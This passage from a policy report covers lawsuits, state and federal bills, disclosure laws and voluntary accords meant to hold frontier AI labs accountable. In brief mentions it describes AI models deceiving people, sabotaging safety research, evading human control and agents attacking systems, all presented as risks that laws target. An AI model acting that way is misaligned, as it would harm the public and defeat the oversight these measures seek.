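- **Unjust enrichment:** the defendants had made money from his donations that they should not be allowed to keep.

Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach, notably through a $10 billion investment in 2023.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial, but she let the main claims continue. In January 2026 she rejected OpenAI's argument that Elon Musk lacked standing because his money had passed through intermediaries. OpenAI also argued twice that he had sued too late. According to the Daily Journal, she rejected that argument both times because Musk presented a different timeline, which put his claims within the three-year limit for breach of charitable trust. A trial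 therefore had to settle the factual dispute.

The trial began in late April 2026 and lasted about three weeks. According to the Free Press Journal, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He sued in August 2024, so the trust claim was in time only if he had no good reason to know of the breach before August 2021. The cutoff for the enrichment claim was August 2022. OpenAI had set up its for-profit business in 2019.

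On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The jurors did not need to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not reach OpenAI's defense of "unclean hands," the argument that Musk had forfeited his claims by trying to hire away OpenAI employees for a rival business. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" (Michigan Public, 2026).

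Musk did not get the court order he had requested, which would have made OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion. The American Bazaar noted that the verdict also removed the threat of a forced restructuring before OpenAI's planned listing. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought an appeal might be difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as when a plaintiff learned of a breach. No decision on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

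Both sides overstated what the case settled. The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), shows that the jurors answered only questions about time limits. Savitt went beyond that when he said the jury had found that Musk's stories were not facts. The verdict also does not set the "precedent to loot charities" that Musk warned of, because it was advisory and concerned only when one donor should have sued. It does not stop an attorney general from bringing a similar claim. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, although the terms Bonta accepted in 2025 make a challenge to OpenAI's restructuring unlikely.

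The case did not settle whether OpenAI's early promises to donors created an enforceable trust, whether the for-profit business breached it, or whether a judge would undo a restructuring years later. Gonzalez Rogers's earlier rulings suggest that a donor with good evidence can at least get to trial, but only by suing quickly. Most of OpenAI's early donors would now face the same time limits as Musk.

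The lawsuit still produced information that no regulator or shareholder had made public. Without the suit, there would probably be no sworn account of why the board dismissed Altman in 2023, or of the two model releases that OpenAI's safety committee delayed.

### Competitors and employees

Competitors have the money and a strong motive to sue, but they normally must show an injury to their own business. In June 2026, a judge dismissed xAI's separate trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal xAI's secrets (Reuters, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). A victory would have protected those secrets rather than the public. A rival that lost customers to a lab's false safety claims might sue for false advertising, but the lab could comply with a ruling by changing only its advertisements.

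Employees can sue if a lab breaks their employment contracts or illegally punishes them for reporting a danger. They usually cannot sue a lab just for ignoring its safety policy, because the policy is not normally a promise to them. They may have more influence as witnesses than as plaintiffs. Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever provided some of the most important testimony in Musk's case, and California's complaint against OpenAI quotes a warning by current and former employees about losing control of AI.

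### Members of the public and the suit against five developers

A person injured by a model can sue. It is much harder to sue over a risk that everyone shares, especially before any harm has occurred. In Law360's September 2026 article *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon*, lawyers were skeptical that anyone could go to court to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Two months later, on November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and Platkin was one of their lawyers. The nonprofits argued that developing frontier AI is itself an unlawful business practice, and did not ask the court to enforce any particular safety promise.

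Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices to which they object:

- using AI systems to improve AI systems repeatedly;
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that their developers could lose control of.

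The nonprofits also call this conduct a public nuisance. In California, a private plaintiff can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it causes them a special injury, different from the harm to everyone else. This may be why the nonprofits relied on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that violate other laws.

The Unfair Competition Law has its own standing rule. Until 2004, anyone could use it to sue on behalf of the general public. Voters then passed a ballot measure limiting private lawsuits to people who had lost money or property because of the practice they were challenging. The nonprofits say they meet this test because they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

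A 2023 California Supreme Court decision supports the argument. The California Medical Association had used staff time to respond to a policy of the insurer Aetna, and the court held that this could count as a loss of money or property. The staff time had to serve the association's existing mission and could not go toward preparing the lawsuit. So the nonprofits have a plausible case for standing, but they will have to show what they spent and why.

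The nonprofits have asked for a very broad order. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), it would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint. It would also bar them from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the companies themselves. The complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. If that is right, a lawsuit for damages afterward would be a poor substitute for preventing the harm. But warnings about what AI might do don't prove that each company's current work is unlawful.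 A judge would also have to decide how to measure whether one system is "more capable" than another, and supervise five companies for as long as the injunction lasted. Many judges would prefer to leave such a policy to a legislature.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling. Some of the same companies also face a lawsuit with nearly the opposite complaint, that they illegally agreed to slow AI development.

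### Commitments that no outsider can enforce

Critics of voluntary commitments argue that a promise provides no accountability if nobody outside the company can enforce it. If only the company can decide whether it has kept a promise, it can excuse itself whenever keeping the promise is against its interests.

Companies do keep some of these promises. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training and testing as its unreleased model Astra approached the "critical" level for hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, though no outsider had a clear right to demand the pause. But OpenAI had also said in the framework that it would update the document to specify the necessary safeguards before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had classified Astra as critical without making the update. The company had already restarted its largest training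 run on August 28.

Concern for its reputation can make a lab keep a promise, but only if people are likely to find out about a breach. On June 27, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not have to be stopped. The company did not tell the public about the resulting attack until July 21, so the attack could not reduce customers' trust before then.

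Pressure from staff can be stronger, and in 2023 it helped reverse a decision of OpenAI's board within days. But the employees wanted their chief executive back, and many had money at stake, so staff pressure does not necessarily support safety commitments. Employees who resign in protest can warn the public, but they leave fewer people inside the company to object.

Fear of government action may have had more effect. After Florida asked for limits on new models in September, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The timing does not prove that Florida caused the pause, but the threat of a court order gave OpenAI a good reason to be cautious. Florida's threat was credible because its attorney general had standing to sue, so this is only a partial counterexample to the critics' argument.

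The critics are therefore right that unenforceable promises do not make a company accountable, even though they sometimes change what it does. But companies may promise less if their promises can be enforced. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for work with outside evaluators, while the narrower framework OpenAI wrote to comply with California law says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input." A government that considers outside testing essential would do better to require it than to penalize only the companies that break a promise to do it.

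## Legislative consent: what it is and the forms it takes

A lawsuit can hold a lab to existing law or to its own promises, while a requirement of legislative consent would bind the lab whatever it had promised. No American legislature has such a requirement for AI models, but early American legislatures required their consent to form a corporation.

### When each company needed its own act

In the first decades of the United States, people who wanted to form a corporation generally had to persuade a state legislature to pass an act creating it. This act, called a special charter, set out what the company could do, and legislators could attach conditions. Charters for turnpikes and bridges often capped the tolls. Many bank charters expired after a fixed number of years, so the owners had to ask the legislature for another.

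Until *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), it was unclear whether a legislature could change an existing charter. Dartmouth held a royal charter from 1769. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature renamed it Dartmouth University, enlarged its board of trustees from 12 to 21, and created a board of overseers with a veto over the trustees. The old trustees sued. The Supreme Court held that the charter was a contract and that New Hampshire had violated the Constitution's ban on states impairing contracts.

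Justice Joseph Story pointed out in a separate opinion that a legislature could avoid this problem by reserving, when it granted a charter, the power to alter it. States did so, first in individual charters and later in general statutes and constitutions. Delaware's reservation, § 394 of its corporation statute, makes the statute part of every company's charter and allows the legislature to amend or repeal the statute. A Delaware lab therefore has no contractual right to the company law that was in force when it incorporated.

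Special charters fell out of favor. They took up legislators' time, and the power to grant a valuable privilege to one group and refuse it to another invited bribery. New York's constitution of 1821 required two-thirds of each house to approve every new corporation. General incorporation, which lets anyone who files the right papers and pays a fee form a company, was the more lasting solution. New York had passed an early law of this kind for manufacturers in 1811, and by the end of the century many state constitutions banned special charters for ordinary businesses.

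Delaware's constitution of 1897 contains such a ban, and it also forbids the legislature to amend an existing business's charter by special act. Legislators therefore could not write a rule about model releases into OpenAI's charter. They would have to pass a general law, such as one covering every Delaware corporation that trains models above a certain size.

General incorporation ended legislatures' routine consent to the existence of companies. It did not stop them from requiring consent to particular activities.

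### Four forms of control

A legislature can control an activity in at least four ways, which differ in who decides and what happens if the legislature takes no further action.

| Form | Who decides | If the legislature does nothing more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban until the legislature acts | The legislature, usually for a whole industry at once | The activity stays illegal |
| Case-by-case approval by vote | The legislature, for each project | The project cannot go ahead, unless the law treats silence as approval |
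| Approval delegated to an agency | The agency, under standards in the law | The agency keeps deciding |
| Power to revoke a charter | Usually a court, at the request of an official | The company carries on |

The first two are legislative consent in the strict sense. When a legislature delegates approval, it consents once to a system and leaves the individual decisions to officials. Congress, for example, has given the Food and Drug Administration the job of approving new medicines.

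Revocation normally comes after the conduct that legislators object to, so it is a penalty rather than a form of consent. Delaware's attorney general can already ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a company's charter for abusing its powers. Revoking a large business's charter is so drastic that managers may doubt anyone would do it.

### Why Congress can consent only by passing a law

For about fifty years, Congress often gave the executive branch a power and kept a veto over its use. Depending on the statute, one house, both houses or a committee could cancel an official's decision without involving the president. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

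Jagdish Chadha came to the United States on a student visa and stayed after it expired. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation. Federal law allowed either house of Congress to overrule such suspensions, and in December 1975 the House of Representatives did so for Chadha and five other people, without debate or a recorded vote.

The Court held that the House had acted unconstitutionally. The House's resolution was a legislative act because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. Apart from a few exceptions listed in the Constitution, such as the Senate's approval of treaties, Congress can take such actions only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president to sign or veto. Two weeks later the Court upheld a ruling against a veto by both houses, so even a measure that both houses pass must go to the president.

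*Chadha* concerned a veto, but the reasoning also applies to approvals. If a statute prohibited the release of certain models until a House committee approved them, the committee's vote would change what a lab could lawfully do, making it a legislative act by a few members. To give binding consent, Congress would have to pass a bill or joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Either house could refuse consent much more easily, by never holding a vote.

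The decision restricts what Congress can impose by statute, not the conditions a company may write into its own charter.

Congress can make its own consent easier to obtain by setting deadlines and limiting delay. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, a state could object to a federal nuclear waste site, and the objection stood unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving the site within 90 days of continuous session. Nevada objected to the Yucca Mountain site in 2002. Both houses passed the resolution, and President George W. Bush signed it that July. Despite this approval, a later administration and Congress stopped supporting the project, and the site has never opened. An AI statute could use a similar procedure for individual models.

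### Three bills in Congress

None of three prominent AI bills in the Congress of 2025–2026 would have legislators vote on individual models. One bans construction until Congress passes further laws, another requires testing but not approval, and the third combines a permanent ban with approval by a new department.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers, including work already under way. Its definition covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts whose equipment has the very dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI computing, whatever the site is used for.

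The moratorium would last until Congress enacted laws ensuring that the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, that workers share in the economic gains, and that new data centers meet a list of requirements. The data center requirements include not raising consumers' electricity bills and letting affected communities approve or reject construction. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

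This is a ban until the legislature acts, and the second condition matters most. A court would struggle to decide whether a law "ensures" that workers benefit from AI, but it could easily tell whether Congress had ended the moratorium. The list of goals also could not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without achieving any of them.

Under the bill, a lab could still train and release models using the data centers it already had. The moratorium on construction is meant to pressure Congress to pass a law on model releases, and an agency could give the approval that law would require. The bill would let the Secretary of Energy inspect sites and demand information, but it sets no fine for breaking the moratorium.

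Sanders announced the bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to a slowdown. Both had made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too. The bill partly addresses this by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, but it would halt construction at home without waiting for those countries to act.

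U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on September 29, 2025. The bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and provide code, training data, model weights and other information on request. A developer that did not comply could not lawfully deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

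Under the bill, the department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, but the text contains no approval step. A developer that had cooperated fully could release the model even if the report was alarming. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, a critical article in a libertarian magazine, nonetheless describes the bill as requiring "testing and approval" before deployment and quotes Dean Ball, a policy analyst, calling it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." Ball's concern has some basis, because officials could keep requesting information and treat a developer that resisted as out of compliance.

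The definition of "deploy" covers only access outside the developer's custody, including publishing the weights. A lab could therefore use a dangerous model internally without triggering the ban on deployment. The duty to take part in the program could begin before deployment, because the bill's definition of developers includes companies that take steps to start a training run.

The bill would require Congress's consent only for a new definition of the systems it covers. The Secretary of Energy could propose one, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This satisfies *Chadha*, because a joint resolution goes to the president. A consent rule like this can also protect companies from regulators. If labs learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the old threshold would remain until both houses and the president agreed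 to change it.

The bill requires the department to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. Congress could later use those recommendations to require approval. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Earlier that month, their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, presented the bill as a way to hold labs to their own promises to stop development if it became unsafe. The sponsors complained that no company had taken meaningful steps to back up those promises. This was somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had partially paused training in August.

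The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines this as a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the testing bill.

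*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, gives the job of establishing safety rules to a new federal agency. Stan reports that the pause would end when this Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress would therefore impose the pause and the executive branch would lift it, although MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, opened its report by saying that the pause would last until Congress established the rules. Congress could still prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department, and a president who opposed the law could end it early by approving weak rules.

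After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This would partly revive the old system of special charters, but an agency rather than a legislature would decide who gets one.

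Another part of the bill could leave the department with few frontier models to approve. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic." The six listed include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive humans, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

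Reason argues that this would outlaw models the labs already have, and the sponsors' press release supports the argument. In it, they said that today's models could automate research to build smarter AI and could get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed characteristic. Under the bill, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a lab might be able to make a model legal by changing it. But if nobody knew how to remove these capabilities reliably, the approval process would amount to a ban on the most capable models.

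The penalties include up to 20 years in prison and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. States charter nearly all American corporations, so a federal law that dissolved one this way would be unusual. Dissolving a company would not delete its models, which may be why the bill has the agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

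Employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Even the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the nonprofits that later sued five developers, called for a more measured approach. In November, Casar said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, would be an important priority in the next Congress and might win Republican support.

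| Bill | Who must comply | What it forbids | What lifts the bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data center bill, S. 4214 | Anyone building or upgrading an AI data center | Construction and upgrades | New laws, one of which expressly ends the moratorium |
| Testing bill, S. 2938 | Developers of systems above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Deployment without taking part in the program | Taking part and providing the requested information |
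| Superintelligence bill, S. 5493 | Everyone for the permanent bans; developers of systems at or above 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the pause | Superintelligence and its precursors; work on advanced AI during the pause | For the pause, a staffed department with rules, followed by its approval; for the permanent bans, only another law |

None of the three had become law by early December 2026. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) record no action on the two older bills after each was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. All three will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

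### Nuclear power in Hawaii and Vermont

Some states have required legislative consent for nuclear power plants. Hawaii added this requirement to its constitution in 1978. Nobody may build a nuclear fission power plant or dispose of radioactive material there without prior approval by two-thirds of each house of the legislature.

Hawaii has never had a commercial nuclear plant, and there is no well-known case of a company asking for the vote. The rule may have discouraged applications, but Hawaii's small, separate island grids would have been a poor fit for the large reactors of the period anyway. The rule's main legal advantage is that a later legislature can't repeal it by a simple majority, as it could if the two-thirds requirement were only in a statute.

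Vermont used its power to refuse consent. The energy company Entergy bought the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant in 2002 and agreed to seek permission from a state agency, the Public Service Board, to run it after March 2012, when the plant's federal license was due to expire. The decision had been delegated to the board, but in 2006 Vermont's legislature passed Act 160, which barred the board from giving permission unless the legislature voted to approve first.

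In February 2010, soon after a radioactive leak was discovered at the plant, the state Senate voted 26 to 4 against a bill to approve continued operation. The House did not need to vote, because approval required both chambers. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission nevertheless renewed the plant's license for 20 years in March 2011, and Entergy sued the state the next month.

In January 2012 a federal judge, J. Garvan Murtha, struck down Act 160. The Supreme Court had held in 1983 that states may restrict nuclear plants for economic reasons, but that the Atomic Energy Act leaves radiological safety to the federal government. Vermont argued that its legislators had been concerned with matters such as cost and the state's energy future. Murtha examined recordings of their debates, including a committee discussion in which a legislator suggested finding another word for safety, and concluded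 that safety had been their main motive.

A federal appeals court agreed in August 2013 that federal law preempted the act. Entergy closed the plant anyway at the end of 2014, mainly because cheap natural gas had made it unprofitable; the Vermont legislature's refusal to consent had little to do with it.

### What a state vote on AI models would involve

Vermont lost because a federal statute had already assigned nuclear safety to a federal agency. A state that required a vote on AI models would face the same problem if federal law took over the regulation of AI safety. Without such a federal law, the state's legislators could openly give safety as their reason. They should do so in any case, because courts may read the debates, and an invented economic purpose could make the state's law look like an evasion.

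The legislature would also need a constitutionally valid way to give its approval. *Chadha* interprets the federal Constitution and does not bind the states, but most state constitutions have similar rules on how a bill becomes law. Courts in Alaska, New Jersey and several other states have struck down legislative vetoes on comparable grounds. A state could avoid the problem by requiring approval through an ordinary law, which the governor could veto, or by putting the approval requirement in its constitution, as Hawaii did.

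A harder problem is that AI models, unlike nuclear plants, do not stay in one state. A state can regulate training in data centers on its territory and the sale of AI services to its residents. The Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld a California law on pork from farms in other states, suggests that a state may set conditions on products sold within its borders if it does not favor local businesses. But a lab could train a model elsewhere and release it in the other 49 states, and the state's residents could probably download any published weights. Companies might also argue that a ban on publishing a model violates their freedom of speech.

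Timing would be difficult too. After Act 160 passed, Vermont's legislature had almost six years to consider one plant before its license expired. Labs release new models every few months, while the Texas legislature, for example, meets in regular session for at most 140 days every two years. If every major release needed a vote, Texas would have to call special sessions or make companies wait up to a year and a half for the next regular one.

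The nuclear precedent fits a large AI data center much better than it fits a model. A data center takes a long time to build, the state knows where it is, and its owner cannot move it to avoid a vote. A state legislature could require its own approval before construction and set conditions on the training done there. This would give the legislature a say over some training runs, but not over models trained in other states.

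## Government powers that stop short of legislative consent

Governments can influence how a lab makes decisions without approving those decisions. They can require the lab to publish and follow safety procedures, negotiate promises with its managers, order it to shut down a model, or hold a share that carries a veto.

### Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage,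 in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or evading human control.

The framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the procedures. The legislature left the content to the company. A lab can comply with a lax risk threshold if it publishes the threshold and keeps to it. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

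SB 53 may do more to inform directors. It requires large developers to let employees who work on these risks report dangers anonymously, and to share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. In 2023 OpenAI's directors relied heavily on one executive's memo, and a channel like this could have given them more sources, at least on safety.

The public learns much less than state officials do, because California's public records law does not cover incident reports or employees' reports to the state. Officials may pass the reports to the legislature, and from 2027 they must publish anonymized annual summaries.

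New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows California's approach. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to changes, which became law in March 2026. The changes removed that ban. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

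New York still goes further than California in some respects. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will monitor compliance and can write detailed rules. Large developers must pay for the office and file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

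The European Union's AI Act has the strongest penalties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer trained it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, even if training has not ended. It must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market.

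| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's Department of Financial Services and attorney general | European Commission |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
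| Start of enforcement | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 for fines |

For a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for a single violation.

Companies can show that they comply with the European law by following its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. In that chapter, signatories promise to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking systemic risks, from the board down. They also promise to continue developing a model, or release it, only if they find its risks acceptable under criteria they set themselves.

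All three laws affect releases, since developers must assess a model's risks and, in California and New York, publish a summary by the day they deploy it. The laws also affect training somewhat, through their rules on internal use and, in Europe, early notice. A sale of control requires little more than paperwork, such as updating the disclosure statement in New York when ownership changes. None of the laws restricts a change of mission.

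### OpenAI's legal framework and the Codex dispute

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 for the Californian and European rules. This safety framework is narrower than the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in the announcement as still the foundation of its approach to serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers of capability for each of three dangers: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. If the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. But the company uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a new tier. This is sensible when tests are imperfect, but it would make a breach hard to prove. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the new document, which has legal force, omits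 the older voluntary framework's commitment to stop further development once a model reaches critical capabilities.

A dispute three months earlier showed how much the wording can matter. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes it as the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors that sent suspicious traffic to a less capable model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this was not enough because, according to Fortune (2026), it read the Preparedness Framework as also requiring safeguards against the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. If OpenAI released the model without safeguards its own framework required, it broke SB 53.

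OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to act autonomously over long periods. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report.

To succeed with this defense, OpenAI would have to persuade a court that its reading was right, not just sincere. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. Clarifying a rule in the safety report for the model it applies to is also a poor substitute for changing the framework in advance. The Midas Project could not test its own reading in court, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. After the Hugging Face incident, Fortune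 (2026) reported that experts had similar doubts about whether OpenAI had properly protected models it used internally on a large scale.

Even a clear violation of SB 53 might not cost OpenAI much. The law provides for a fine but does not mention an order to withdraw a model. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies on other laws, under which a court can order changes to the company's testing.

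### Federal preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they thought would obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard." Mondaq reports that the aim was to avoid 50 discordant state standards. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would need to convince a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. DWT thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

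An act of Congress would be the clearest way to override the two state laws. The White House asked Congress in its National Policy Framework for AI to preempt state laws that regulate AI development. Congress had tried before without success. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* at the end of September 2026 that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation on the labs' safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. No federal statute appears to have overridden either state law by early December.

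SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. In principle, the executive branch could therefore exempt a lab from part of the act by negotiating a contract.

*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that federal law replace state law only on risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks. States would keep their consumer protection and injury laws. This would override much of SB 53 but still let California sue over deceptive safety claims. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a House bill from Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs that would instead set a federal minimum and let states go further. Testers assigned by the government would check models before their release or broad internal use.

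States have meanwhile kept legislating. Illinois passed the first law requiring annual outside audits of large AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. It is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

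- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from accessing other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

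The accord therefore covers training and release, but not a sale of control or a change of mission. It also does not require anyone outside the company to approve a model.

At first the companies had no deadlines. In early December, they agreed with the administration to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for the technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. By that date they will also "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

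Some signatories already have suitable committees. Anthropic's board has one for safety and risk, and OpenAI has its Safety and Security Committee. At SpaceX, a committee could report a problem, but the board could not dismiss Elon Musk if he ignored the report.

The accord imposes no penalty on a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. A company that openly withdrew would probably face bad publicity and an angry administration, which could matter if it wanted federal contracts. A company that pretended to comply would take a greater legal risk. If it falsely said that an auditor had approved its controls, it could breach SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and investors might sue if it were a listed company. These laws give the promises some force, as long as companies make public claims about how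 they are carrying them out.

Agreements like this depend on the president who makes them. The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023 and from another group that September (The White House, 2023). Trump later reversed Biden's executive order on AI. His administration moved back toward safety testing in May 2026, when the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Kornbluh objects that this testing is secret and voluntary, and that the government's testing center has a budget of about $10 million a year. With that budget, the center will struggle to check what six of the world's richest companies tell it.

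### Orders to shut down a model

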